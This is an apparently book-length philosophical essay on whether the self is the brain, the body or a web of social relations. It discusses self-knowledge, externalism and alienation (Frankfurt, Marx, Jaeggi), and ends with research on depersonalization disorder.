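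1. When someone feels that their legs are crossed, they cannot be wrong only about whether they are the one whose legs are crossed.
2. Judgements like this express a basic kind of self-awareness.
3. So people's most fundamental conception of themselves is of something with a body.

Newstead objects that step 1 assumes what Evans needs to prove. Descartes could agree that the woman cannot mistake whose legs she feels, but say she is aware of her body, not her self. Evans's conclusion is also limited to how people think of themselves. A night watchman whose alarm is connected to a single warehouse never has to ask which warehouse is on fire, but he is not the warehouse. A defender of the brain view can likewise say that a brain never has to ask whose legs it feels, because its nerves normally run to only one pair.

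In *Self and World*, Cassam (1997) goes further than Evans and claims that being conscious of oneself requires being aware of oneself as a physical object with a shape and a location. Zahavi disagrees. Mach could not conclude that he was shabby just from knowing that the man in the mirror was shabby. He also had to recognise the man as himself, which required already knowing something about himself. Shoemaker used this kind of reasoning to argue that not all self-knowledge can come from perceiving oneself as an object. Zahavi adds that if all conscious experience involves some self-consciousness, as he thinks it does, Cassam's requirement would imply that infants and many other mammals have no conscious experience.

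Zahavi accepts that people are aware of their bodies when they pick up a cup, but he follows Merleau-Ponty in denying that they are aware of their bodies mainly as objects. His objection is about what bodily awareness is like, not whether people have it, so it does not favour the brain view.

### Crossed nerves

A more direct objection to Evans is that surgeons might connect one person's nerves to another person's brain. Salje (2017), in *Crossed wires about crossed wires*, imagines that kidnappers have secretly connected Ann to another victim, Bob. When Bob's nose tickles, Ann has an experience just like a tickle in her own nose and concludes that her nose tickles. She seems to have detected a real tickle and to be wrong only about whose nose it is in.

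Salje argues that the story does not establish this. For the case to refute Evans, Ann must know that somebody's nose tickles, and she must know it in the way people ordinarily feel their own bodies. We learn from the story only that Bob's tickle causes her experience and that the experience feels normal. Someone could deny that Ann knows about any tickle, since she has no idea that her experience comes from Bob. Someone could also deny that feeling another person's nose through a cable is the same way of knowing as feeling one's own.

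Morgan gives another reply, comparing Ann with someone who sees a tiger and mistakes it for one called Tony. That mistake rests on the false belief that the tiger in front of them is Tony. Ann does not infer that her nose tickles from a belief that a certain ticklish nose is hers, because she has no such belief. She feels a tickle and judges that it is in her nose. Morgan concludes that she has not misidentified anything in this sense, and argues that stricter definitions of misidentification do not help Evans's opponents either. Most philosophers who have discussed the question disagree with him.

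Evans accepted that such connections could cause trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought*, he thought that if someone's bodily sensations came from one person and their introspective knowledge from another, their "I" would not refer to anybody. This is hard to believe, because if all of Ann's bodily sensations came from Bob and she thought "I want to go home", she would still seem to be thinking about herself. Brinck also notes that Evans limited his claim to normal conditions, and that it is unclear how to define "normal" without arguing in a circle.

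Patients who deny that their left hand is theirs make a different mistake from Ann's, because they fail to recognise part of their own body. Other philosophers have used such disorders, along with illusions of body ownership, to argue that people can also be wrong about who is having a sensation. *Somatoparaphrenia, the Body Swap Illusion, and Immunity to Error through Misidentification* (2016) replies that these cases do not meet the conditions for refuting Shoemaker.

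If introspection is one part of a brain monitoring another, surgeons could presumably cross those connections between two people, just as they could cross nerves. Ann's brain might then detect Bob's boredom, and she might judge that she was bored. So crossed nerves may not show that people know their minds more securely than their bodies, and may not favour the brain view. A defender of the brain view who thinks that crossed nerves refute Evans would have to explain why crossed connections between brains would not refute Shoemaker.

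### Thoughts that depend on the surroundings

So far we have assumed that what someone thinks depends only on the person. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, a man called Oscar says "water is wet" on Earth, and his double says the same words on the other planet. Their brains match, if we ignore the water in them. Yet Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double about the other liquid.

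In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge gave an example in which a man's belief depends on how other people use a word. A man with arthritis in his joints comes to think that he has it in his thigh too. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines that the man has the same body and history but lives among people who use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh" there, he expresses a different belief, which may be true. Externalism is the view that the contents of some thoughts depend on a person's surroundings in this way.

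If externalism is right, a brain scan alone could not show whether someone was thinking about water or the other liquid, because Oscar and his double would have identical scans. But the two men can't tell the difference by introspection either, so they may seem not to know what they are thinking.

Paul Boghossian developed this worry in 1989 with a case known as slow switching. Suppose someone moves Oscar to the other planet while he is asleep. At first his "water" thoughts are still about H₂O, but after he has lived there long enough, they come to be about the local liquid. He notices no change. If he later learns that such switches happen, he won't be able to say which liquid he was thinking about on a certain day. Boghossian argues that since Oscar hasn't forgotten anything, he didn't know which liquid it was on that day either.

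One answer is that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A woman who read the time from a reliable clock may stop knowing what time it was if someone misleads her into thinking the clock was broken. Similarly, Oscar might have known what he was thinking until he learned about the switches.

Burge replied to the general worry in 1988. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", his thought includes the thought that water is wet. Whatever makes the included thought about H₂O makes the whole thought about H₂O too, so he cannot be wrong about what he is thinking by mixing up the two liquids. This reply works for current thoughts, but it does not explain how people know what they have believed for years or what they thought last week.

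Donald Davidson argued in 1987 that a thought can depend on the surroundings and still belong to the person who has it, just as sunburn is a condition of the skin even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. He also explained first-person authority by the difference between speaking and interpreting. A listener has to work out what Oscar means by "water", but Oscar does not have to interpret himself, because what he regularly uses the word for helps determine what it means. He may still be unable to explain the word correctly. Burge's patient, for example, talked about arthritis without knowing that it affects only joints.

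In 1991 Michael McKinsey raised a different problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Oscar can know, without investigating his surroundings, that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. If externalism is true, philosophers can show by reasoning alone that nobody could think this unless certain things existed outside them, such as water.
3. So Oscar could find out that those things exist just by reflecting on his thoughts.
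4. But nobody can find out in this way that there is water.
5. So either externalism is false or Oscar cannot know what he is thinking without investigating his surroundings.

Step 2 is doubtful. Burge had already allowed that someone might think about water in a world without any, for instance if scientists there had theorised about how hydrogen and oxygen could combine. Externalism requires contents to depend on surroundings in some way, but it doesn't require the thing a thought is about to exist. McKinsey could reply that if thoughts don't depend on anything definite outside the person, externalism is a very weak claim. Some philosophers question step 3 instead, because a person may already need to assume that there is water to use the argument.

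Putnam used similar ideas in 1981 to argue that nobody can truthfully say "I am a brain in a vat". Suppose a brain has always been in a vat, connected to a computer. The brain's word "vat" has never had any connection with real vats, so it cannot refer to them. At most it refers to something in the computer's simulation, and the brain is not in a simulated vat. So the sentence is false when such a brain thinks it, and also false when an ordinary person says it.

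This argument does not cover a woman whose brain was put in a vat yesterday, because her word "vat" still refers to vats. It also does not show that her experience would be different in a vat, because Block's claim is about what an experience feels like, not what it represents.

Externalism does not by itself imply that the self extends beyond the brain. A photograph is of a particular house because light from that house struck the film, but the house is not part of the photograph. Similarly, other people's use of "arthritis" may help to determine what a man believes without those people becoming part of him. A defender of the brain view can accept that his brain has a belief whose content depends on his doctor's language. To get from externalism to the social view, we would need a further premise, such as Taylor's claim that there is no self apart from a person's understanding of who they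 are.

### Finding out and making up one's mind

Evans noticed that people often find out what they believe by thinking about the world rather than their own minds. A man who wonders whether he believes his brother will repay a loan thinks about his brother's wages and past promises. If he decides that his brother will repay it, he can say "I believe he will."

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the American philosopher Richard Moran uses this idea to distinguish finding out what one believes from making up one's mind. To find out, the man might study his own behaviour and notice that he has already planned how to spend the money, which is evidence anyone else could use. To make up his mind, he has to consider whether the belief is true, and what he concludes is normally what he believes. His wife can't reach that conclusion for him, even if she can predict it.

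Moran thinks that first-person authority over beliefs and many other attitudes comes from this ability to make up one's mind, not from an especially good view of what goes on in one's mind. He describes someone who learns from a psychoanalyst that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She finds the evidence convincing, but when she thinks about the death, she sees nothing to blame the parent for. She knows about her anger much as she might know about a stranger's, and cannot state it as her own view of what happened.

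Someone who treated all their attitudes this way would be estranged from them even if they reported them all accurately. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has decided to stop. If he treats his decision only as evidence of what he will do, he may reasonably doubt that he will keep to it, since he has gone back on such decisions before. But whether he gambles tonight is also up to him, and he avoids deciding if he only tries to predict what he will do.

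A scan has the same limitation. If it predicted that a man would forgive his brother, he would still have to consider whether his brother deserved it. This suggests that a perfect scanner could not replace every kind of self-knowledge. It is not an argument against the brain view, because his brain might do the considering.

Moran's account does not cover everything people know about themselves, such as whether they have a toothache, which nobody decides. People can also reach a conclusion without being changed by it. For example, a passenger may sincerely judge that flying is safe but still grip the armrest. Moran can say that this passenger should learn of his fear from his behaviour, as long as he keeps asking whether the fear is justified.

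The account also suggests that a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's survey who said she chose a pair of stockings for its knit may have been defending her choice rather than trying to report its cause. But the pairs were identical, so the knit was a poor reason to prefer one of them. She could still be wrong about both what caused her choice and whether it was justified.

### What other people know better

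Other people sometimes know better than we do what we used to think. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students to write essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write the essays moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said they had held their new opinion all along. The experimenters knew this was wrong because they had the students' earlier answers.

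Other people can also find the causes of someone's behavior by comparing cases. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, but they persistently denied that the others had influenced them. People who only read descriptions of the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference, so being an outsider is not an advantage in itself. Latané and Darley found the effect by comparing people who were alone with people in groups.

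A wife has some of the same advantages. She can see her husband's face when his brother phones, and may have noticed over several years that he is always short-tempered afterwards. If he says he was only tired, she can point out that he was cheerful before the phone rang. She may also understand better than he does what counts as resentment, just as the doctor understood what counts as arthritis.

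This fits the social view, but the other views can explain it too. A doctor may know that a patient has diabetes before the patient knows it, and nobody concludes that the doctor is part of the patient. The wife may likewise know about her husband's anger before he does because she has better evidence.

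## What alienation is on each view

A man who learns from his wife that he resents his brother may believe her and still feel that the resentment has nothing to do with him. Some philosophers would say he is alienated from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Alienation* defines alienation as a problematic separation between a subject and an object that belong together.

The subject of alienation is usually a person, but it can be a group, such as citizens who feel cut off from their government. The object can be a job, a sister, the natural world or the person's own desires. An architect who stops caring about buildings after loving them all her life may be alienated from her work, but her lack of interest in the constitutional ties between New Zealand and the island of Niue is not alienation, because those ties never had anything to do with her. A relationship can also be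 bad without being alienated, as when a woman who finds no meaning in anything outside her family has too little distance from it.

Saying that two things belong together means that it is rational, natural or good for them to be connected. People who agree on the facts of someone's life can therefore disagree about whether she is alienated. For this reason, *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity* leaves the word "problematic" out of its basic definition, to keep describing a separation distinct from judging it.

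A person can also be alienated from something that belongs with them but isn't part of them. Two sisters who have not spoken since their mother's funeral are alienated from each other, and we can explain this without the social view. The three views of the self disagree mainly about self-alienation, in which a person is separated from something that is part of them.

### Feeling alienated and being alienated

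A new teacher may feel like an impostor even though the job suits her and her pupils trust her. She feels alienated from her work, but nothing except that feeling separates her from it. A man may spend forty years in a job that uses none of his abilities and enjoy every day of it. If people need to use their abilities to live well, he is alienated without feeling it.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought that many people were in the teacher's position. In his view, the modern family, economy and state allowed people to fulfil themselves, but many failed to see this and felt like strangers in their own society. Karl Marx thought that workers under capitalism were alienated and usually felt it, while the owners were alienated too but felt at ease. In 1964 the philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued that almost everyone in rich countries was alienated but had come to enjoy the circumstances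 that estranged them.

The remedy for alienation depends on the diagnosis. Hegel wanted people to understand their society better, and Marx wanted them to overturn it. Marx's diagnosis is harder to establish, because someone has to claim to know better than the contented man what his life lacks. But the teacher's feeling is real even though her job suits her, and it may make her resign.

### Desires that a person disowns

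If the self is the brain, a desire produced by a man's brain cannot easily be separate from him, because it is already inside him. A defender of this view would naturally explain the separation by the man's attitude, saying that he is alienated from the desire because he does not identify with it.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of identification, which he did not base on the brain view. *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) starts from people's ability to stand back from their own thoughts and feelings and respond to them. People usually accept what they find, often without noticing. But Frankfurt imagines suddenly having a desire to kill his beloved son and being horrified by it. The desire is real, but he thinks it gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that his love for his son outweighs. It is like a muscle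 spasm, which happens in a person's body but is not something the person does.

Frankfurt calls such desires "externalized". If one is too strong to resist, it moves the person by force and without authority, as a tyrant would. His most famous example, from 1971, is a drug addict who hates his addiction. In a passage that Pomona College quotes, Frankfurt writes that this addict can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him to take the drug.

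In 1971 Frankfurt explained this by distinguishing levels of desire. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants not to act on that desire, and he identifies with the second desire. Peeters observes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that this ranking both describes the addict's desires and gives some of them a special standing. It is not obvious why they deserve it. The addict might want to give up drugs only because his father shamed him, and might wish he could stop caring what his father thinks. If the second desire needs the support of a third, the third may need the support of a fourth, and so on without end.

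To stop this regress, Frankfurt appeals to a clear commitment by the person. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan doubts that all unfree people have such commitments, and recalls having been a smoker who felt no conflict about smoking. An addiction can apparently restrict someone's freedom without feeling alien to them.

An attitude can also belong to a person who disowns it. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes a husband who is sure that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously when making plans. He knows this about himself and always checks before committing to anything. His wife may be grateful for the checks and still reasonably regret that he needs them. Her regret makes sense only if the thoughtlessness is his, even though he disapproves of it and never acts on it.

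The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky combines an account like Frankfurt's with the brain view. *[SEQ RERUN] Which Parts Are “Me”?* summarises his 2008 essay as holding that a person exists entirely within their brain, although some of what happens there is not part of them. Yudkowsky describes three responses to a loss: thinking only about how sad the loss is, thinking "I feel sad", and wishing that one's brain would not produce the sadness. In the third case, the person treats the feeling as something the brain imposes on them. Yudkowsky found this useful when he noticed his brain rewarding him for having power. But he suspects, with regret, that the habit also distances him somewhat from the grief and joy that he accepts as his own.

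He thinks people choose where to draw the line around "me" rather than discover it. That makes the line unlikely to mark what "I" refers to. A man who decides that his envy is not part of him has still envied his colleague, and if she asks, the honest answer is "I did". When he says "that isn't me", he probably means that he does not want to be like that. Someone who is their brain can wish it would stop worrying, just as a man can wish he would stop biting his nails.

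Treating alienation as a failure to identify has a further problem. Frankfurt is better off for disowning the desire to kill his son, so his failure to identify with it is not a troubled separation. Suppose instead that a woman grew up among people who despised ambition in women, and that she now treats her own ambition as foreign to her. She does seem alienated from it. But if identifying with a desire is what makes it hers, her ambition isn't hers, and she has lost nothing that belongs with her. The same would be true of Moran's patient and her anger with her dead parent.

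A defender of the brain view therefore needs another standard for what belongs to a person. One possible standard is whether a desire fits with the rest of the person's life. The woman's ambition fits most of what she enjoys and admires, while the desire to kill fits nothing else in Frankfurt's life. This standard seems reasonable, but it comes from looking at a person's life as a whole, and it doesn't require the person to be a brain.

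### Work, the body and other people

On the bodily and social views, self-alienation can be more than an attitude, because a self includes activities and relationships that can go wrong whatever the person thinks of them. Marx describes four forms of this alienation in *Estranged Labour*, part of his 1844 manuscripts.

A weaver in a nineteenth-century mill makes cloth that belongs to the owner, and the more she weaves, the richer and more powerful he becomes compared with her. Her weaving is not her own either, because she does it under his orders and only to earn a living, so she feels at home only when she is not working. Marx thought that free and conscious activity distinguished human beings from other animals, so the weaver, who uses this activity merely to stay alive, is also separated from her human nature. Finally, she is separated from other people. Marx argued that if her work is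 alien to her, it must belong to somebody else, and that a person's relation to herself becomes real only through her relations to others.

Marx adds that work of this kind estranges a person from "his own body". He also calls nature a person's "inorganic body", because people would die if they stopped exchanging matter with it. This goes too far if it means that nature is literally part of a person. The weaver depends on wool and bread, but the wool is not part of her, and the bread becomes part of her only when she eats it. Marx's account of alienation doesn't need this claim, because he also suggests that life is activity. If he is right, the weaver sells part of herself when she sells a day's work. On the brain view, she rents out her arms, which are not part of her self.

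A defender of the brain view can agree that the mill is bad for the worker and that she is alienated from her work, just as the sisters are alienated from each other. The disagreement is over whether she is also alienated from herself. Marx's answer depends on his claim about human nature, and someone who thinks people are naturally idle would consider her dislike of the loom natural.

Fuchs is concerned with estrangement from the body. According to Suhrkamp's *In Defence of the Human Being*, he offers a "humanism of embodiment" against people's habit of turning themselves into objects. In his view, a person both is a living body and has a body that they can look at and use. Sauka, in *Becoming Self*, uses this distinction to explain how estrangement arises. A pianist in the middle of a sonata plays without directing each finger. But when she thinks about her body, she pictures it as an anatomical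 thing, and her society supplies much of that picture. Sauka concludes that anyone who is conscious of themselves is always slightly estranged from their body, and that Western society makes the estrangement worse.

If every self-conscious person is estranged in this way, some of the estrangement may be harmless. A woman who examines a mole on her arm treats her arm as an object, but she is looking after herself. Frankfurt makes a similar point about the mind. He thinks that standing back from our feelings exposes us to doubt and dissatisfaction, but that we could not make decisions, have free will or love anything without it. The separation becomes a problem when someone cannot stop standing back. For example, a dancer may become so used to checking her body for faults in the mirror that she no longer enjoys moving.

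The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to explain alienation without Marx's claim about human nature. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Entfremdung* reports that she defines it as "a relation of relationlessness", meaning a relation that still exists but is defective. A man who eats dinner opposite his wife every night with nothing to say to her is probably alienated from her, while a man who divorced twenty years ago and never thinks about his former wife is not alienated from her. This definition helps the social view, because if relations make someone who they are and alienation destroyed those relations completely, nobody would be left to be alienated.

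In Jaeggi's view, an alienated person lacks "appropriation", or making one's life one's own. Her four main examples are an academic who has lost control of the direction of his life, a young professional who cannot identify with the roles he plays, a feminist whose desires conflict with her idea of herself, and a character in a novel who has become indifferent to everything. Frankfurt might say that the feminist has rightly refused to accept these desires as her own, but Jaeggi counts her as alienated because they are part of her life and she has found no way to live with them.

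### Does the brain view itself alienate people?

Some critics think that the brain view helps cause alienation as well as misdescribing it. Keefner, in *In Defense of the Human Being*, a review of Fuchs's book, says that the view that the brain is the true self descends from Descartes's division between mind and body. Taylor gives a longer history of this way of thinking in *Sources of the Self*. Philosophers such as Descartes and Locke, he argues, encouraged people to step back from their bodies, feelings and habits and to treat them as neutral material that reason can inspect and reshape. Taylor calls the result the disengaged self. He does not think it was simply a mistake, because it also gave people a new sense of freedom and responsibility.

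The charge against the brain view can be set out in four steps:

1. A person is a living body that deals with things and with other people.
2. Someone who thinks of themselves as a brain operating a body regards that living body as equipment.
3. To regard what one is as mere equipment is to be separated from oneself in a troubled way.
4. So thinking of oneself as a brain operating a body is alienating.

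As a conceptual argument, this assumes what the brain view denies. If a woman is her brain, then regarding her arms as equipment does not separate her from what she is. A critic could weaken step 1 to say only that her body belongs with her, as a home or a friend does. Step 3 would then have to change too, and the new version is doubtful, since a violinist may be very much at ease with her instrument while knowing it is not part of her.

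Step 2 is also open to question, because a belief about what one is may have little effect on how one lives. Dennett's narrator is convinced that his thoughts occur in his brain, yet he cannot make himself feel that he is in the vat. People who learn that a table is mostly empty space still put cups on it. Likewise, someone could accept Nagel's argument and still dance without thinking of their legs as machinery. Taylor describes a habit of treating one's body as a tool, which is different from believing that one is a brain.

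The charge could instead be that thinking of themselves as brains tends to make people feel more estranged from their bodies, their feelings or other people. To test this, researchers would have to compare people who hold the belief with similar people who do not. They would also have to work out whether the belief or the estrangement came first, since someone who already feels detached from their body may find the brain view attractive for that reason.

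In *Brain*, Bassiri argues from history that the belief that we are our brains does harm. Bassiri says that from the nineteenth century onwards, scientific institutions gained the authority to tell people what they were, and people learned to see themselves as biological things to maintain and improve. Bassiri thinks this now serves the market more than justice. But Bassiri also cites the sociologist Nikolas Rose and the anthropologist Emily Martin, who observed that people with a mental illness can find relief in the thought that their brain is disordered and that they did not cause the illness, so the same belief might estrange one person and comfort another. Much of the harm Bassiri describes also comes from what companies and governments do with brain science, and a person could believe that they are their brain and still refuse to buy products that promise to optimise it.

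Yudkowsky regrets his distance from his feelings, but he attributes it to reflecting on them, not to believing that he is in his brain, so his regret doesn't clearly support the charge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* (1998) notes that reflecting on one's beliefs or values can weaken one's attachment to them. This could happen to someone who knows nothing about the brain.

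Even if the causal claim is right, the brain view could still be true. A man who finds out that his wife married him for his money may feel like a stranger in his own house, but his feeling that way doesn't mean she married him for love. Existentialist philosophers such as Jean-Paul Sartre and Albert Camus thought that the world would never be a home for human beings, and that it was better to face this with courage than to deny it. Moloney reports in *Questioning our technological aspirations* that Fuchs considers the reduction of thought and feeling to brain circuits part of a self-image that is both illusory and damaging. Evidence that this self-image is damaging is not evidence that it is illusory.

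Taylor's own theory, that there is no self apart from self-understanding, allows a closer connection between the belief and its truth, but this does not straightforwardly help the critics. If a woman thoroughly understood herself as a detached controller of her body, then on this theory she would to some extent become one, and it would be hard to say what she was alienated from. Taylor could answer that she cannot fully become one, because she still depends on a language and on values that she learned from other people and did not choose from a neutral standpoint. But then she is wrong about something in herself, so the self is not simply what she takes it to be.

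### How can my own body feel wrong?

The bodily view has its own difficulty explaining how a person who is a living body can find that body foreign. A woman with severe arthritis may feel that her hands have turned against her. People with gender dysphoria feel distress because their body or the sex they were assigned at birth does not match their gender. A trans man may feel that his breasts have never had anything to do with him. A defender of the brain view can explain this simply by saying that the self is in the brain, and the brain is attached to a body that does not suit it.

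However, this explanation would rule out both views. Frankfurt mentions obsessive thoughts, such as the thought that the sun is about to explode. People with such thoughts may say that something is wrong with their brain. If a body that feels wrong could not be the self, neither could a brain that feels wrong. It is more plausible that people can find fault with what they are, as a man can hate his own temper and still be the one who loses it.

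A defender of the bodily view can also say that the trans man's distress, his sense of how he wants to move and dress, and his breasts all belong to one living body, which is in conflict with itself. The view does not require him to keep any particular part of his body. As Locke pointed out, a man who loses a hand is still the same person, and the trans man can likewise be the same living body after surgery. The view also does not imply that he ought to accept his body as it is, because a claim about what someone is does not settle what would be good for them.

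This reply explains how a body can feel wrong, but it makes the slogan "I am my body" less appealing. If a person can rightly say that part of their body does not belong with them, then being part of their living body is not enough to make something properly their own. Defenders of the bodily view need a further standard, just as defenders of the brain view did for the woman who disowned her ambition.

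### Where does the critic stand?

The social view faces a similar question. Suppose a woman grew up as the heir to a family hotel. She learned what counts as good work from her parents, everyone in the town knows her as their daughter, and she now runs the hotel but feels that she is living someone else's life. If these relations make her who she is, it is hard to see what standpoint she could reject them from. Having such a standpoint would suggest that there is more to her than her relations, but without one her complaint seems to have no basis.

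One reply is that she does not have to reject everything at once. She may have learned from a schoolfriend or a novel that people can choose their work, and she can use that to criticise what she learned from her parents, much as someone can complain about the English language in English. This fits Kyselo's claim that a self depends on having relations with others but not on any single one. It is a good reply for a person whose relations conflict, but it helps less if her family, friends and books all agree, though she may then also be less likely to feel alienated. Marx and the contented man disagree about whether she could be alienated without feeling it.

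Jaeggi replies that the hotelier has no hidden true self to find. Older accounts often treated overcoming alienation as getting back something a person once had. For Jaeggi, the circumstances the woman was born into are foreign to her until she does something with them. She might make the hotel her own by running it in a way she believes in, or make her life her own by selling the hotel. Whether she is alienated depends on how she comes to lead her life, not on whether that life matches something that was in her from the start. So she only needs to be able to take up, change or refuse parts of her situation, and she can do that without a standpoint outside it.

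Jaeggi judges people's lives by the standards they and their societies already accept, above all the modern ideal of directing one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that an ideal is not good just because a culture values it. A nun who has vowed obedience may have given up much control over her life and be at peace with this. Jaeggi could say that the nun made the vow her own when she chose it, but that would be harder to say of a woman whose parents placed her in the convent at six and who never wanted to leave.

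Another worry is that Jaeggi says too little about society, given that her subject is partly social. Her examples are mostly about individuals' thoughts and attitudes, so a reader might conclude that the academic and the young professional just need therapy. *Reconstructing alienation* partly answers this on her behalf by pointing out that people's surroundings always affect what they can will and do. Jaeggi also allows that there may be roles nobody could make their own. The heir to the hotel could sell it, but the weaver's place in the mill might be one of these roles, and if so, no change in her attitude would end her alienation.

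Jaeggi's account leaves open what does the appropriating. According to the Notre Dame review, she follows Hegel in thinking that a self and its world take shape together through this activity. But a baby has to exist before it can start making anything its own, and the baby might be an animal or a brain. A defender of the brain view could therefore accept nearly everything Jaeggi says about the hotelier and add that the hotelier's brain is what has to make the life its own.

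## Evidence from people who feel estranged from themselves

The hotelier feels that she is living someone else's life, but she doesn't doubt that her hands are her own. People with depersonalization feel detached from their own bodies, thoughts or emotions, often as though they were watching themselves from outside. One person quoted in *A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (2026) noticed their hands and feet moving "as if they did not belong to me". Another said music had become no more moving than "someone mincing potatoes".

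### What people with depersonalization report

The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, a standard questionnaire, has 29 items about how often people have such experiences and how long they last. *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy* (Michal, Reuchlein and colleagues, 2014) lists the items that concern the body. People may feel that they are floating, that their own voice sounds remote, or that they have to touch themselves to make sure they exist. They know that none of this is literally true. A woman with depersonalization says she feels as if she were a robot, whereas patients who disown their left hand after brain damage believe that it is someone else's.

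*The Prevalence of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* (Yang, Millman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that about 1 per cent of the general population has the disorder, in which the symptoms persist and interfere with life. The rate was 5 to 20 per cent among psychiatric outpatients and 17.5 to 41.9 per cent among inpatients. Brief episodes are much more common and may affect up to 74 per cent of people at some point, according to *Childhood and contemporaneous inflammation in depersonalisation and derealisation* (2026). The same paper reports that people with the disorder can wait 7 to 12 years for a diagnosis.

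Depersonalization changes the sense of self, and all three views allow that this sense can go wrong while the self remains. If a woman's feeling that she is outside her body supported the brain view, or the older belief in a soul, then by the same reasoning the detachment that people with depersonalization also feel from their thoughts and emotions would count against the brain view. The woman also has no doubt that she is the one who feels unreal. Zahavi could say that she still has a minimal self, since she herself experiences the strangeness.

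### Counting heartbeats

Damasio thinks the sense of self comes from the brain's mapping of the body. If he is right, people who feel disembodied might be worse at sensing what their bodies are doing. Michal and colleagues expected this when they compared 24 patients with 26 healthy people. In one test, participants counted their heartbeats for up to 75 seconds without feeling for a pulse. In another, they judged whether tones were in time with their heartbeats.

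The patients did about as well as the healthy group on the counting test, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.71, where 1 is a perfect score. They also reported feeling their toes, shoulders and other body parts about as clearly as the healthy group did. Yet they scored 41.8 out of 90 for strange bodily experiences, compared with 0.6 in the healthy group. Michal and colleagues suggest that the patients perceive their bodies normally but have difficulty fitting these perceptions into a sense of who they are.

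The evidence for normal perception is limited. People who did well on one heartbeat test did not reliably do well on the other, so the tests may not measure the same ability. *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* (2014) describes a single patient who was worse than healthy people at detecting his heartbeat.

Recordings of brain activity suggest a subtler difference. The brain produces a small electrical response to each heartbeat. In *Altered patterns of heartbeat-evoked potentials in depersonalization/derealization disorder* (2015), Schulz, Köster and colleagues measured this response in 23 patients and 24 healthy people. Its average size was similar in the two groups, but only in the healthy people did it grow when they paid attention to their hearts. Signals from the heart also affect how people react to a sudden noise, which startles them less if it comes just as those signals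 are reaching the brain. In *Cardiac modulation of startle is altered in depersonalization-/derealization disorder* (2016), Schulz, Matthey and Vögele found that the startle responses of patients with the disorder did not follow this pattern, which suggests a change as low down as the brainstem.

Patients may also differ in how they respond to bodily sensations. In *Emotional Disembodiment and Depersonalization Experiences*, 22 people with the disorder reported listening to and trusting their bodies less than healthy people or people with schizophrenia did. These patients may perceive their bodily sensations fully but not trust them.

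### Making people feel less at home in their bodies

The rubber hand illusion makes people feel that a rubber hand is their own. In *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration*, Moffatt, Roel Lesur and colleagues (2025) tried to produce the opposite feeling in 100 volunteers with no psychiatric diagnosis. The volunteers wore goggles that showed live video of their own arms while they or a researcher stroked the arm with a brush. When the researchers delayed the video by a second, the volunteers' bodies felt less like their own, and their surroundings seemed less real.

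Volunteers who scored higher on the Cambridge scale, which measures everyday experiences of depersonalization, reported more of this detachment, and their scores accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in the ratings. But this analysis used each person's average rating in the task, so the result may partly show that people who often feel detached report more detachment whatever they are watching.

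Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Self‐Referential‐Related Brain Regions in Depersonalization‐Derealization Disorder*, scanned the brains of 66 patients and 66 healthy people at rest. In the patients, activity in the left insula, which processes signals from inside the body, was less closely linked to activity in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. The weaker one of these links was, the more unreal patients found their surroundings. A computer program could tell patients from healthy people with 89 per cent accuracy, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers had chosen the program's measurements by comparing the same two groups. *Presence Is Reality* (2026) still describes research on the brain regions involved as preliminary.

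In *Self-portrait of a Stranger*, Maister and Ciaunica (2025) reconstructed people's mental images of their own faces. People with more symptoms had less accurate but more precise images, as if they were picturing a particular person who was not quite them. Independent judges thought these images looked younger and less emotional than those of people with fewer symptoms.

### A faulty model or a disturbed relation

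According to one explanation, the brain builds a faulty model of the person because it ignores signals from the body. Saini, Ponzo and colleagues (2022), in *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, tested the idea in a computer simulation, which worked roughly as follows:

1. The simulated person's heart races, which normally means danger, but the surroundings look safe.
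2. Nothing the person can do will change either of these signals.
3. The only option left is to treat the signals from the heart as noise.
4. The person's model of their own body then shows a normal heart rate and relies on sight and other outside information.
5. Each episode makes this response more of a habit, so later episodes start more easily and last longer.

Saini and colleagues argue that if the brain silenced most bodily signals in this way, people would feel disembodied. The simulation also resembles the course of the disorder, which often follows panic or severe stress and can become chronic. But the simulation assumes that the person cannot escape and can only dissociate. It therefore shows that such a mechanism could produce depersonalization, but not that it does so in patients.

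Magnetic stimulation provides better evidence that the brain matters. An earlier theory by Sierra and David holds that in depersonalization, areas at the front of the brain suppress the insula too strongly. Saini and colleagues cite two case studies and two trials in which inhibiting these areas temporarily reduced the symptoms. In one patient with depression, exciting the same areas brought on symptoms of depersonalization.

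*It Is Movement All the Way Down* (2025) describes depersonalization as a split between self and body that begins in how people sense and move. People normally pay little attention to the sensations from their own movements, such as the pull of a sleeve as they reach for a cup. Anna Ciaunica and colleagues think that people with depersonalization keep noticing these sensations, so the body becomes something to observe, as it does for a dancer who keeps checking herself in the mirror.

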